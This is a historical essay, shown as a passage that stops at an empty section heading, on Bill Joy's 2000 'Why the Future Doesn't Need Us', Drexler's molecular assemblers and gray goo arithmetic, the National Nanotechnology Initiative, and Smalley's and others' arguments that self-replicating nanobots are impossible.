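# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and Richard Smalley's critique of nanobots

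## Nanotechnology and the idea of self-replicating machines before April 2000

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He warned that products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might one day copy themselves beyond human control and end the human race, and he proposed that people give up some lines of research. Over the next three years, Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and other scientists who worked at the scale of molecules replied that the tiny robots Joy feared could not exist and that fear of them endangered their field. The idea of these robots came from K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could, given the right instructions, build more of themselves.

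Of the three men, Joy had the background furthest from chemistry. He made his name as a graduate student at Berkeley in the late 1970s, when he and a few others reworked Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs, for computers that smaller universities could afford. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), he recalled buying tapes for ten dollars, copying the software onto them and sending them out by the hundred for fifty dollars each. According to the museum's short biography of him, Berkeley Unix was the first open-source operating system with the internet's networking protocols built in. Joy co-founded Sun in 1982 and contributed there to its processors and to the programming language Java. By 1998 he was co-chairing the committee that advised the president on information technology, according to a White House notice (1998). Readers therefore had good reason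 to listen to him about the future of computing, but he had to rely on other people to judge whether anyone could build a molecular machine.

### What an assembler was supposed to do

Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when *Engines of Creation* was published. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, to prepare society for advanced technologies, and he received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991. He traced his idea to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which he read as a proposal for factories that build smaller factories, ending with machines that make products with atomic precision.

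The central device in this scheme is the molecular assembler. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003), Drexler defined assemblers as proposed devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that favor the wanted reactions. An assembler would instead carry a molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, using mechanical force to supply any energy the reaction needed.

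Drexler's 1986 design, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, resembles a factory smaller than a cell. A box of about a million atoms supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape, a long molecule whose bumps carry instructions as holes do in punched paper. These instructions control where the arm moves and when it changes the molecular tool at its tip. Conveyors supply energy and small groups of atoms. The arm adds the groups one by one to an unfinished object in front of it, where they bond on contact. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler expressly denied that such a machine could make everything, and that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in his book only in a section heading.

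The machine described so far does not need to copy itself. To make a replicator, Drexler added more arms, some to hold the workpiece, chemical processors to prepare the raw material, probably a simple computer, and a tape with instructions for making all of these parts and the tape itself. Newspapers, and later Smalley, called the result a nanobot, a word people also use for microscopic robots that do not copy themselves.

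An assembler that cannot copy itself is dangerous in the same way as a machine tool or a chemical plant. Somebody may use it to make a weapon, or it may go wrong, but the harm depends on how many machines people build. A single replicator that escapes, or that somebody releases, can in principle become any number of machines without further work by its makers, and destroying most of them only sets the process back by a few rounds of copying.

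### The arithmetic of gray goo

Drexler estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself by counting its atoms. The extra arms would add about a million atoms each and the computer roughly 100 million, for a total of less than 150 million. He assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumed a speed of a million atoms a second, because fast enzymes, the protein catalysts in living cells, process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to move back and forth fifty million times faster. At that speed, a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about how long a bacterium takes to reproduce under good conditions.

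Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, time enough for 36 rounds of work. A machine that spent the ten hours making something else would have 36 of them to show for it. If what it makes is another replicator, and every copy sets to work as soon as it is finished, the number doubles in each round:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines from one, which agrees with the "over 68 billion" Drexler gives in the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He also says the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. If the atoms are carbon, a machine of a billion atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so a metric ton is some 5 × 10¹⁹ machines. The 66th doubling passes that number, a little over eighteen hours after the start. Drexler calculates that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

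These figures assume unlimited material and energy, and that no copy fails or gets in another's way. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and he noted that the bottle would run dry long before the numbers became astronomical. Whether replication leads to catastrophe depends on what the machines can consume. Copying speed matters less, because even at one copy a day instead of one every 1,000 seconds, there would be 69 billion machines after 36 days.

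In a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler imagined a catastrophe caused by replicators that could survive outside a bottle. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria might spread on the wind and consume the living world within days. He called this gray goo, more to suggest that machines able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass, superior only in competition, than to describe their colour or texture. Replicating assemblers and thinking machines, he wrote, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

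The gray goo scenario therefore depends on both the doubling arithmetic and a separate engineering claim, that someone could build a machine able to extract what it needs from soil, air and organisms faster than living things can respond. The arithmetic is sound. Drexler supported the engineering claim mainly by comparison with bacteria, which already live and multiply in this way. The comparison has some force because it shows that molecular machinery can copy itself outdoors, but it doesn't show that Drexler's kind of machinery, with rigid arms, conveyors and a tape, could do the same.

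Drexler's later designs were less dangerous. In one that Freitas and Merkle describe, the replicator builds in an internal vacuum and draws fuel and raw material from a special chemical bath. A population of these would still reach the trillions in little more than ten hours, but only in the bath. The popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991) also gave less weight to the danger of accidents. The chapter that survives online as the Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* treats accidents as a problem that "seems manageable" and deliberate abuse as a far greater one. Drexler thought that assemblers were coming in any case, and he asked people to prepare for them, not to stop developing them.

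### One word, two subjects

Drexler, by his own account, introduced the word "nanotechnology" for advanced capabilities based on assemblers. His *You have been 'grey gooed'* similarly says that the word described Feynman's vision of nanomachines creating atomically precise products. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists were learning to make and study very small structures by quite different means, and by the end of the 1990s they and their funding agencies were using "nanotechnology" for all of this work. Sandia (2000), one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, defined it as manipulating atoms, molecules or clusters of molecules, or letting them assemble themselves, into structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Drexler eventually stopped contesting the word's meaning and renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

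A carbon nanotube is nanotechnology in the broad sense. It is a very thin tube of carbon atoms that may be strong or conduct electricity well. One may reasonably ask whether it is harmful to breathe in, but it raises no concern about gray goo because it has no means of making another tube. Yet people who meant nanotechnology in the broad sense often used language that suited the narrow one. *Administration and Congress See Promise in Nanotechnology* (2000), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), quotes the documents behind President Clinton's 2001 budget request, which described the essence of the field as the ability to work "at the molecular level, atom by atom". A newspaper reader who had heard of Drexler could understandably have thought that the government meant to build his machines.

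### Smalley's way into the field

Smalley used that language too. He was a professor at Rice University in Houston, where in September 1985 he, Robert Curl, Harry Kroto and their students found that carbon vapour yields an unusually stable molecule of sixty atoms. Overnight he worked out a model of the molecule, with an atom at every corner of a football's panels. He named this family of hollow carbon molecules the fullerenes, after the architect Buckminster Fuller, and the three senior men won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery. Curl, Adams and Weisman (2021), in *Richard E. Smalley*, relate that from 1993 he turned all his research to carbon nanotubes ("If it ain't tubes, we don't do it") and persuaded Rice to put $37 million into a building for nanotechnology. He then began lobbying Congress.

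In their memoir of Smalley, Curl and his co-authors trace this turn to Feynman's lecture and to new microscopes that could show single atoms on a surface. In the letters that Baum introduced, however, Smalley told Drexler that *Engines of Creation* had fascinated him when he first read it in 1991, and that reading it was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He also thanked the Foresight Institute for its contributions to the field. Some of this praise may be politeness, since the letter goes on to criticise Drexler's machines, but Smalley did not need to give a date and a cause, especially in print to an opponent. The two accounts are also compatible, because Feynman's lecture inspired Drexler too. Smalley kept the enthusiasm he had found in Drexler's book but rejected the assembler, which he was already criticising by 1997.

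The two camps still appeared together in June 1999, at a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on the prospects of nanotechnology. The witnesses included both Smalley and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who advocated assemblers (Foresight Institute, *Historical Interest*). Smalley, who was ill with cancer and thin from chemotherapy, told the members that scientists would soon be building working things at the smallest possible scale, "atom by atom, with the ultimate level of finesse" (quoted in Lok, 2013).

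### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

What Smalley wanted from Congress was money for a national programme. Federal support for the field was scattered among agencies, and a panel of their officials had proposed to pull it together and double it to roughly $500 million a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Raising the Nanotech Flag* (1999). President Clinton took up the plan. On January 21, 2000, at the California Institute of Technology, he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, or NNI, which was to coordinate and fund nanoscale research across the government. A fact sheet of the same day, the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), gives the sums in millions of dollars:

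| Agency | Fiscal year 2000 | Request for fiscal year 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 217 |
| Department of Defense | 70 | 110 |
| Department of Energy | 58 | 96 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 36 |
| Department of Commerce | 8 | 18 |
| NASA | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | **270** | **497** |

About 70 per cent of the new money was to fund university research. The fact sheet warns that many of the goals might take twenty years or more. It lists a combined $28 million for worker training and for ethical, legal and social questions, and does not mention self-replicating machines.

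Clinton proposed the NNI, and Congress funded it through the yearly budget. Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000) reported in November 2000 that the six agencies received $423 million for fiscal 2001; a later tally, the White House's *Nanotechnology R&D*, puts the first year at $464 million. The programme had been running for three years by December 3, 2003, the date of its statute, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Curl and colleagues instead date the NNI's founding to a law that President George W. Bush signed in the summer of 2001. The 2003 act, in the words of the White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), "puts into law programs and activities supported by" the NNI. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and ordered a study of responsible development that was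 to consider self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into natural environments.

On April 5, 2000, Smalley and three other scientists briefed a group of senators. The part of his talk printed in AIP's *Senate Science and Technology Caucus Holds Briefing on Nanotechnology* (2000) is about chemistry, physics and materials science, where funding had been flat for years and young faculty were scarce. He argued that nanotechnology would grow out of these subjects and draw students back to them. The senators were friendly, but the $497 million was still only a request, and Congress would not begin drafting the spending bills until May.

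## Joy's case for relinquishment, and replies from those who took the danger seriously

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) explains why Joy came to fear robots before it turns to nanotechnology. Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for blind people, in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil held that progress would speed up until people became robots or merged with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear somebody with Kurzweil's record describe them as a near prospect.

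Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on two ways that machines better than people at everything might end human freedom. People might hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until nobody could run society without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need everyone else. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but thought his reasoning deserved an answer. Joy found a similar prospect in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

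None of this requires a machine that copies itself. Joy cited self-replication to explain why he put genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) in a single warning.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

"A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many." He had worked on computer networks for twenty-five years and had seen programs replicate out of control, but the worst they could do was disable a machine or bring down a network. An engineered germ, a nanobot or a robot that multiplied would do its damage in the physical world. Two decades of trying to make computers reliable also made him doubt that people would build such things safely, because he thought engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design.

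He then compared GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large-scale operations. GNR would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals and small groups could cause accidents or commit abuses once possible only for states. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

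Joy's fear that knowledge alone could be dangerous was already reasonable for genetics in 2000. It would apply to nanotechnology only after someone had built the first assembler, a condition Joy passes over. An assembler might make another from cheap materials, but somebody has to make the first one without an assembler, using whatever equipment the job turns out to need, and in 2000 nobody knew how.

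Joy's last reason for alarm was that companies were developing GNR for profit and in competition with one another, and there was no profit in publicising the dangers. Governments had developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories. He thought the Manhattan Project showed how hard it is to stop even a project under one government's control. Its physicists had started work because they feared a German bomb, but carried on after Germany surrendered, in Joy's view mainly because the first test was nearly ready. In a worldwide market, far more people would each have to decide to stop.

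### Joy's changes of mind about nanotechnology

When Joy first read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s, it calmed him, because he felt less need to stay up all night solving problems if nanotechnology was going to make almost everything cheap and cure almost every disease. He enjoyed describing Drexler's ideas to newcomers and giving them the homework of creating a vampire with nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. He was aware of the dangers, and at a Foresight conference in 1989 he said that scientists could not do their science and ignore the ethics. Then conversations with physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to internet software.

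In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its chapters on danger. He now thought some of Drexler's safeguards were naive, and he judged the breakthrough needed to build assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

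Joy based his forecast about robots on the same news. He had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010. With molecular electronics, it might continue until 2030, when computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, equivalent to a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough computing power for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described.

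Progress in molecular electronics is weak evidence that assemblers are possible. A molecule that switches a current does not pick up and position other molecules, let alone build a copy of itself. Joy connected the two by arguing that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative and draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. Investment might well speed up work on assemblers if they are possible, but it has no bearing on whether they are, which is what the physicists had made him doubt. Joy reports no new answer to their doubts.

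Joy takes his description of what could go wrong straight from Drexler. He quotes the passage on "gray goo", in which artificial plants and bacteria crowd out real ones, then remarks that such an end could come from a simple laboratory accident. Drexler had urged people to prepare because replicators might otherwise be impossible to stop. Joy also cites *Unbounding the Future*, but only for its promises, such as cheap solar power and the return of extinct species. He doesn't mention that it treats accidents as manageable.

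### Shields, escape and relinquishment

Drexler's proposed preparations included an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the living world, made of nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from turning on the living world itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He compared it with President Reagan's plan for a national defence against nuclear missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had called nonsense, though Clarke thought that local defences, at vast expense, might let through only a few per cent of the missiles. A leak would be more dangerous with replicators than with missiles, because a warhead that gets through destroys one city, while a replicator can rebuild the whole attacking force.

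Some people proposed leaving Earth instead. Joy asked who would be responsible for the majority left behind, and whether the danger might simply follow the emigrants. The plan he describes also relied on probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star, so the emigrants would depend on the same capability they were fleeing.

Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, these weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy to copy, so a country that developed them did the hard part for its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the renunciation to other states.

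Joy wanted inspection of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protection for intellectual property so that companies would accept it. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even when doing so would seriously harm them personally. He doesn't say which experiments they would have to give up.

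This omission matters because, as Joy himself says, the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped. He also admits that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. By his own reasoning, they are among the hardest things to police, and without a list of forbidden work, inspectors would not know what to look for.

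The biological convention, which had no inspection system, illustrates the difficulty. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay. Joy does not mention the programme, although his note on the treaties cites a talk by Matthew Meselson, the biologist who led the investigation that traced the outbreak to the plant.

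The Soviet breach does not show that the American renunciation was a mistake, because that decision never depended on Soviet honesty. Joy's reason for it, that one country's research makes it easier for the next to build a weapon, still holds. If the few groups able to build a first assembler chose not to, they might delay it for years. But Joy feared a technology with which one small group could do irreparable harm, and a treaty that most people keep protects much less against that danger than against ordinary weapons.

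### Rules for replicators

Drexler's circle began working on a narrower answer before the essay appeared. In February 1999, Drexler and Merkle took part in a Foresight Institute workshop in Monterey, California, on rules for research into molecular nanotechnology. The institute invited Joy to a further discussion in May 2000, where his suggestions included requiring developers to carry insurance. It released the first public version of the guidelines on June 14. Its press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), put the full development of the technology "still decades away".

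The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making a device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They could also give it an expiry date. To prevent evolution, they would encrypt its stored plans so that any copying error turned the whole plan into nonsense and the replicator failed. Living cells can evolve because they survive many copying errors, and natural selection works on the occasional useful one.

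The Foresight Institute group declined to endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This is a good argument against Joy, but it also counts against voluntary guidelines, which the same 0.01 per cent would ignore. Guidelines are better than a ban only if responsible researchers who keep working can build defences before anyone else builds a weapon. Joy had denied that they could when he rejected shields, so the disagreement about bans depends on whether a defence can work. The institute hoped that the rules would eventually become specific enough to support enforceable law. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) had reached its sixth draft by April 2006.

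Kurzweil, who had prompted Joy's worries in a conversation, took a similar position. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought the technologies impossible. He expected self-replicating nanomachines to take at least a decade, and probably more than two. But he opposed giving up a field as broad as nanotechnology. He argued that it came from a general trend towards smaller components, pursued in countless separate projects, and that a ban would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on it.

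Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and gave the Foresight rule against replication in the wild as an example. Another was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator carries no plans of its own and has to obtain them from a secure central server. No bacterium can work that way, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect. He described his difference with Joy as one of "granularity". Joy had written of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies without ever saying how broad they were, so the two men may have disagreed less than the word "relinquishment" suggests. Others wanted a broader halt. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, lists the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political thinker Francis Fukuyama as joining Joy in calling for a moratorium.

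Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which replicate and do harm, but far less harm than the benefit computers bring. He argued that deadlier replicators would prompt a much stronger response. They might, but people learned to control computer viruses by recovering from many infections, and Joy's case concerns a first failure from which nobody recovers.

### How fast replicators could consume the living world

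Whether a defence could work depends partly on how much time it would have. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, a company that aimed to build assemblers, tried to calculate this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), which lists Joy's essay as its first reference. The paper renames gray goo "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. (It also quotes Drexler's passage, but mistakenly includes Joy's sentence about a laboratory accident as part of it.) Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited energy, and machines already spread around the globe, such replicators could consume the living world in a little over two hours.

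Waste heat makes that impossible for any design he could foresee. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of replicators from living matter would release about 100 megajoules. There are roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet warmed by four degrees gives off, in his simplified model, about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. Dividing the energy by that rate gives the time needed to get rid of the heat:

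5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nineteen months

Freitas rounds this to twenty months. Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more, making them easier for satellites to detect. He also thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that it was highly unlikely to arise by accident.

The calculation undermines Drexler's picture of a biosphere reduced to dust in days, but it is less reassuring about a deliberate attack. If the attackers don't mind being noticed, the temperature limit is the boiling point of water, and the final round of copying could then take as little as twelve days. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had claimed that an ideal process might release a thousandth as much, which would cut the twelve days to about seventeen minutes, though Freitas knew of no design that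 could do this. In another of Freitas's scenarios, airborne replicators powered by sunlight go from dimming the sun by a detectable one per cent to blocking it completely in about three and a half hours.

For that case Freitas proposed a fine net covering the whole Earth, carried by tiny non-replicating robots and launched from a million sites. People would have to build it beforehand, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. His conclusion that early detection leaves time for a response therefore depends on the kind of shield that Joy distrusted. Freitas worked for a company trying to build assemblers, but he agreed with Joy that people should stop experimenting with self-copying machines that forage for themselves. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on such experiments, exempting computer simulations.

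### The society around the machines

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his colleague Paul Duguid made a different objection within weeks of the essay. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists foresaw an apocalypse. Both groups had looked only at the technology and overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and neighbours of failed reactors that slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until the year before, when consumer boycotts began and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

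John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid had worked with Drexler and Merkle at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and they thought simulations there had shown that molecular devices were feasible in theory. But nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working system. They wrote that Joy had made the futurist's usual mistake of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. This is a fair description of how Joy gets from molecular electronics to gray goo.

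Brown and Duguid's historical examples help their case less, because boycotts and regulators can restrain a seed company or an electricity utility that needs customers, permits and large sites, while Joy was concerned with people who would need none of these. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a later version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) granted that the potential for self-replication posed a profound challenge, and asked readers to consider it in its social context. They had also acknowledged in their first reply that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, as they believed the warnings of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had done. On that view, Joy could have been right to give his warning even if his predictions turned out to be wrong.

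Drexler came to regret part of his own warning. In 2004 he wrote that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. He had expected readers to feel some discomfort, but not that swarms of self-replicating bugs would dominate the public's idea of the field. Given another chance, he would have picked a less catchy name than gray goo, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he suggested would have attracted less notice. He would also have started earlier to describe molecular manufacturing as done by a desktop machine no more mobile than a printer. He and Chris Phoenix had by then argued that such factories would be simpler and more efficient than replicators, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He still held that physical law allowed one, but he now thought the chief danger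 was what people would choose to do with powerful technology.

Joy estimated that the breakthrough to assemblers would come by about 2020, but as of late 2026 nobody has built one. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, calls the nanomachines Joy imagined a science-fiction cliché and notes that the nanotechnology people got consists mostly of materials, such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. Joy's other dated forecast, which was closer to his own profession, was that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. It has more than three years left and looks much stronger, even though the molecular electronics on which he based it never replaced silicon chips. In 2000 Brown and Duguid thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. AI programs now converse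 fluently, complete long programming jobs and solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, although robots remain clumsier than people at much everyday physical work and none of them manufactures its own successors.

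## The nanoscientists' case that the fear was groundless and harmful

Smalley's first answer to the alarm was mild. On August 11, 2000, four months after Joy's essay, he was asked on National Public Radio's *Science Friday* whether nanotechnology might get out of control. He said that such discussions usually turned to self-replicating robots, and that this, "at the moment, is a silly concern". He expected more substantive dangers to appear as the technology grew more powerful, but because positioning atoms would not be "simple and overnight", people would have time to notice the dangers and deal with them, as they had in genetic engineering. In this answer, recorded in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators*, he neither mentions Joy nor says that the robots are impossible. He differed from Joy here mainly over whether there would be time to respond, since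 Joy feared that the first accident would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

By mid-October at the latest, Smalley had gone from saying that nanobots were not yet possible to saying that they never would be. He made the case in a paper for a National Science Foundation workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology, which Foresight Institute's *NSET releases report on societal implications of nanotechnology* dates to September 28 and 29. His audience included the officials who funded the field, and Congress was still considering the first budget of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). In the paper, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he told them that nanotechnology could draw young Americans to science as nothing had since Sputnik. He said that people had feared forbidden knowledge since the Garden of Eden, and that in 2000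 they feared the nanobot, which he called "an impossible, childish fantasy". He urged the country not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare it away from nanotechnology.

Smalley named nobody in this passage. He said he had "fundamental reasons" but gave only one, that assembling complex molecules is much subtler than the dreamers appreciate. In the same paper he described his own field as building "one atom at a time", which is how a newspaper reader would have pictured a nanobot working. The proceedings came out in March 2001, but according to Drexler's notes to a later open letter, *Chemical & Engineering News* had already quoted the line about the nightmare dream on October 16, 2000.

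### The rebuttal in Science

The scientists' reply to Joy reached a wide scientific readership on November 24, 2000, when the journal *Science* published *Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?* by one of its reporters (Service, 2000). Service opened with Joy's definition of relinquishment and wrote that the essay had felt to nanoscientists like a bucket of ice water. By his account, they shrugged it off at first, but after the news had spread worldwide and the Foresight Institute had issued its guidelines, they began to argue at meetings that what "Joy and others" feared was implausible or simply wrong. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, wanted researchers to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

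Block objected to the way Joy extrapolated. Besides molecular electronics, Joy had relied on experiments in which simple peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, catalysed their own reproduction. Block thought it was a mistake to infer from this that engineers could build complex machines that do the same. Nobody had "a clue how to build a nanoassembler", he said, let alone one that could reproduce. Living cells do reproduce, but they need separate systems to store information, produce energy, make proteins and move nutrients about.

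Viola Vogel, a nanoscientist at the University of Washington, added that cells are far larger than the nanoscale. Viruses are small enough, but they multiply only by taking over a cell's machinery, so even in nature no nanoscale structure copies itself unaided. Her point counts against very small replicators, but a runaway machine could be larger. Drexler allowed a replicator a billion atoms. If they were carbon packed as tightly as in diamond, they would fill a cube about 180 nanometres across, which is already too large for the usual definition of nanotechnology. A machine the size of a bacterium would be larger still and no less dangerous.

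Smalley went further than either of them. "To put it bluntly, I think it's impossible," he told Service, and this time he gave his reasons. You cannot move one atom into place and ignore the atoms around it, because a chemical reaction is "the concerted motion of at least 10 atoms". As a new bond forms, the neighbouring atoms shift too and may bond in unwanted ways. To control the outcome, a robot would therefore need about ten arms, one for each atom. But a nanometre is only as wide as eight oxygen atoms, and the arms are made of atoms too, so ten of them would not fit around the reaction. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that, even if the arms did fit, they would have to release their atoms on command, and atoms that readily form bonds would also bond to the fingers. (He had raised both problems three years earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists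 Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.) He advised people not to worry about self-replicating nanobots, which he said were not real and never would be.

In an e-mailed reply, Joy agreed that nobody could yet build a nanobot, but said that this was little comfort when progress was so rapid. He said that in twenty or thirty years, some mixture of chemical self-assembly and a little directed placement of atoms might produce synthetic organisms that preyed on cells as viruses do. Critics might find fault with particular schemes, he said, but "where is the reasoned argument that says this is impossible?" He asked whether the world had to wait for a gray goo accident before it acted.

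### Who had to prove what

A few paragraphs earlier in the same article, Smalley had given a reasoned argument against a robot that handles atoms one by one, but Joy was now describing something closer to an artificial germ. A virus functions without fingers or the equipment for reproduction that Vogel and Block found missing.

Even so, Joy shared the burden of proof. He had asked scientists to give up research that might cure diseases, and if the lack of proof that disaster is impossible were reason enough, they would have to give up almost all research. He needed to show at least a plausible route from work then under way to a machine that copies itself in the wild, and Block was right that he hadn't. Because extinction would be so great a loss, Joy didn't have to show that it was nearly certain, but he still had to say which experiments could lead to it. Irwin Feller, a policy researcher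 at Pennsylvania State University, made a related point when he told Service that all things may be possible but society does not value them all equally.

Smalley's "never" was harder to defend than Block's remark that nobody had a clue, which was enough to calm people about the near future. To rule nanobots out for good, Smalley had to exclude every design, including those nobody had thought of yet, and he had argued against only one. He knew the risk of making such a claim, because *The Washington Monthly* had quoted him in October 2000 as saying that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong". Drexler later quoted the remark back to him.

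Smalley made the same case to general readers in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. The subtitle raises the question of how soon the robots envisaged by Drexler will arrive and ends, "The simple answer is never." Finney (2001) copied long passages to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* and remarked that they held little new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms. They do explain the ten atoms better. Smalley wrote that the electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so a bond depends on more than the two atoms it joins. He granted Feynman's point that there was plenty of room at the bottom, but said there was not *that* much room. Smalley's claim about sticky fingers is weaker than his conclusion. He wrote that it will "often be impossible" to release an atom in the right spot, then concluded that self-replicating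 mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". A machine that often fails may be useless, but more argument is needed to show that it cannot exist.

George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, put the case more carefully in the same issue. In *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001) he made both of Smalley's objections, comparing the assembler's task to building a fine watch with bare fingers from parts covered in glue. But he began from the fact that living cells are already full of nanomachines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by following instructions in a strand of RNA. Cells had once changed the whole planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air and adding oxygen. Nobody yet knew how to build a self-replicating machine of any size, so Whitesides saw nothing to fear from gray goo "for the foreseeable future". He thought anything that could copy itself from materials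 in the environment would be a cause for concern, but that it would probably be a chemical system as complex as a primitive bacterium, which is fairly close to the synthetic organisms in Joy's e-mail.

### Enzymes, water and the laboratory

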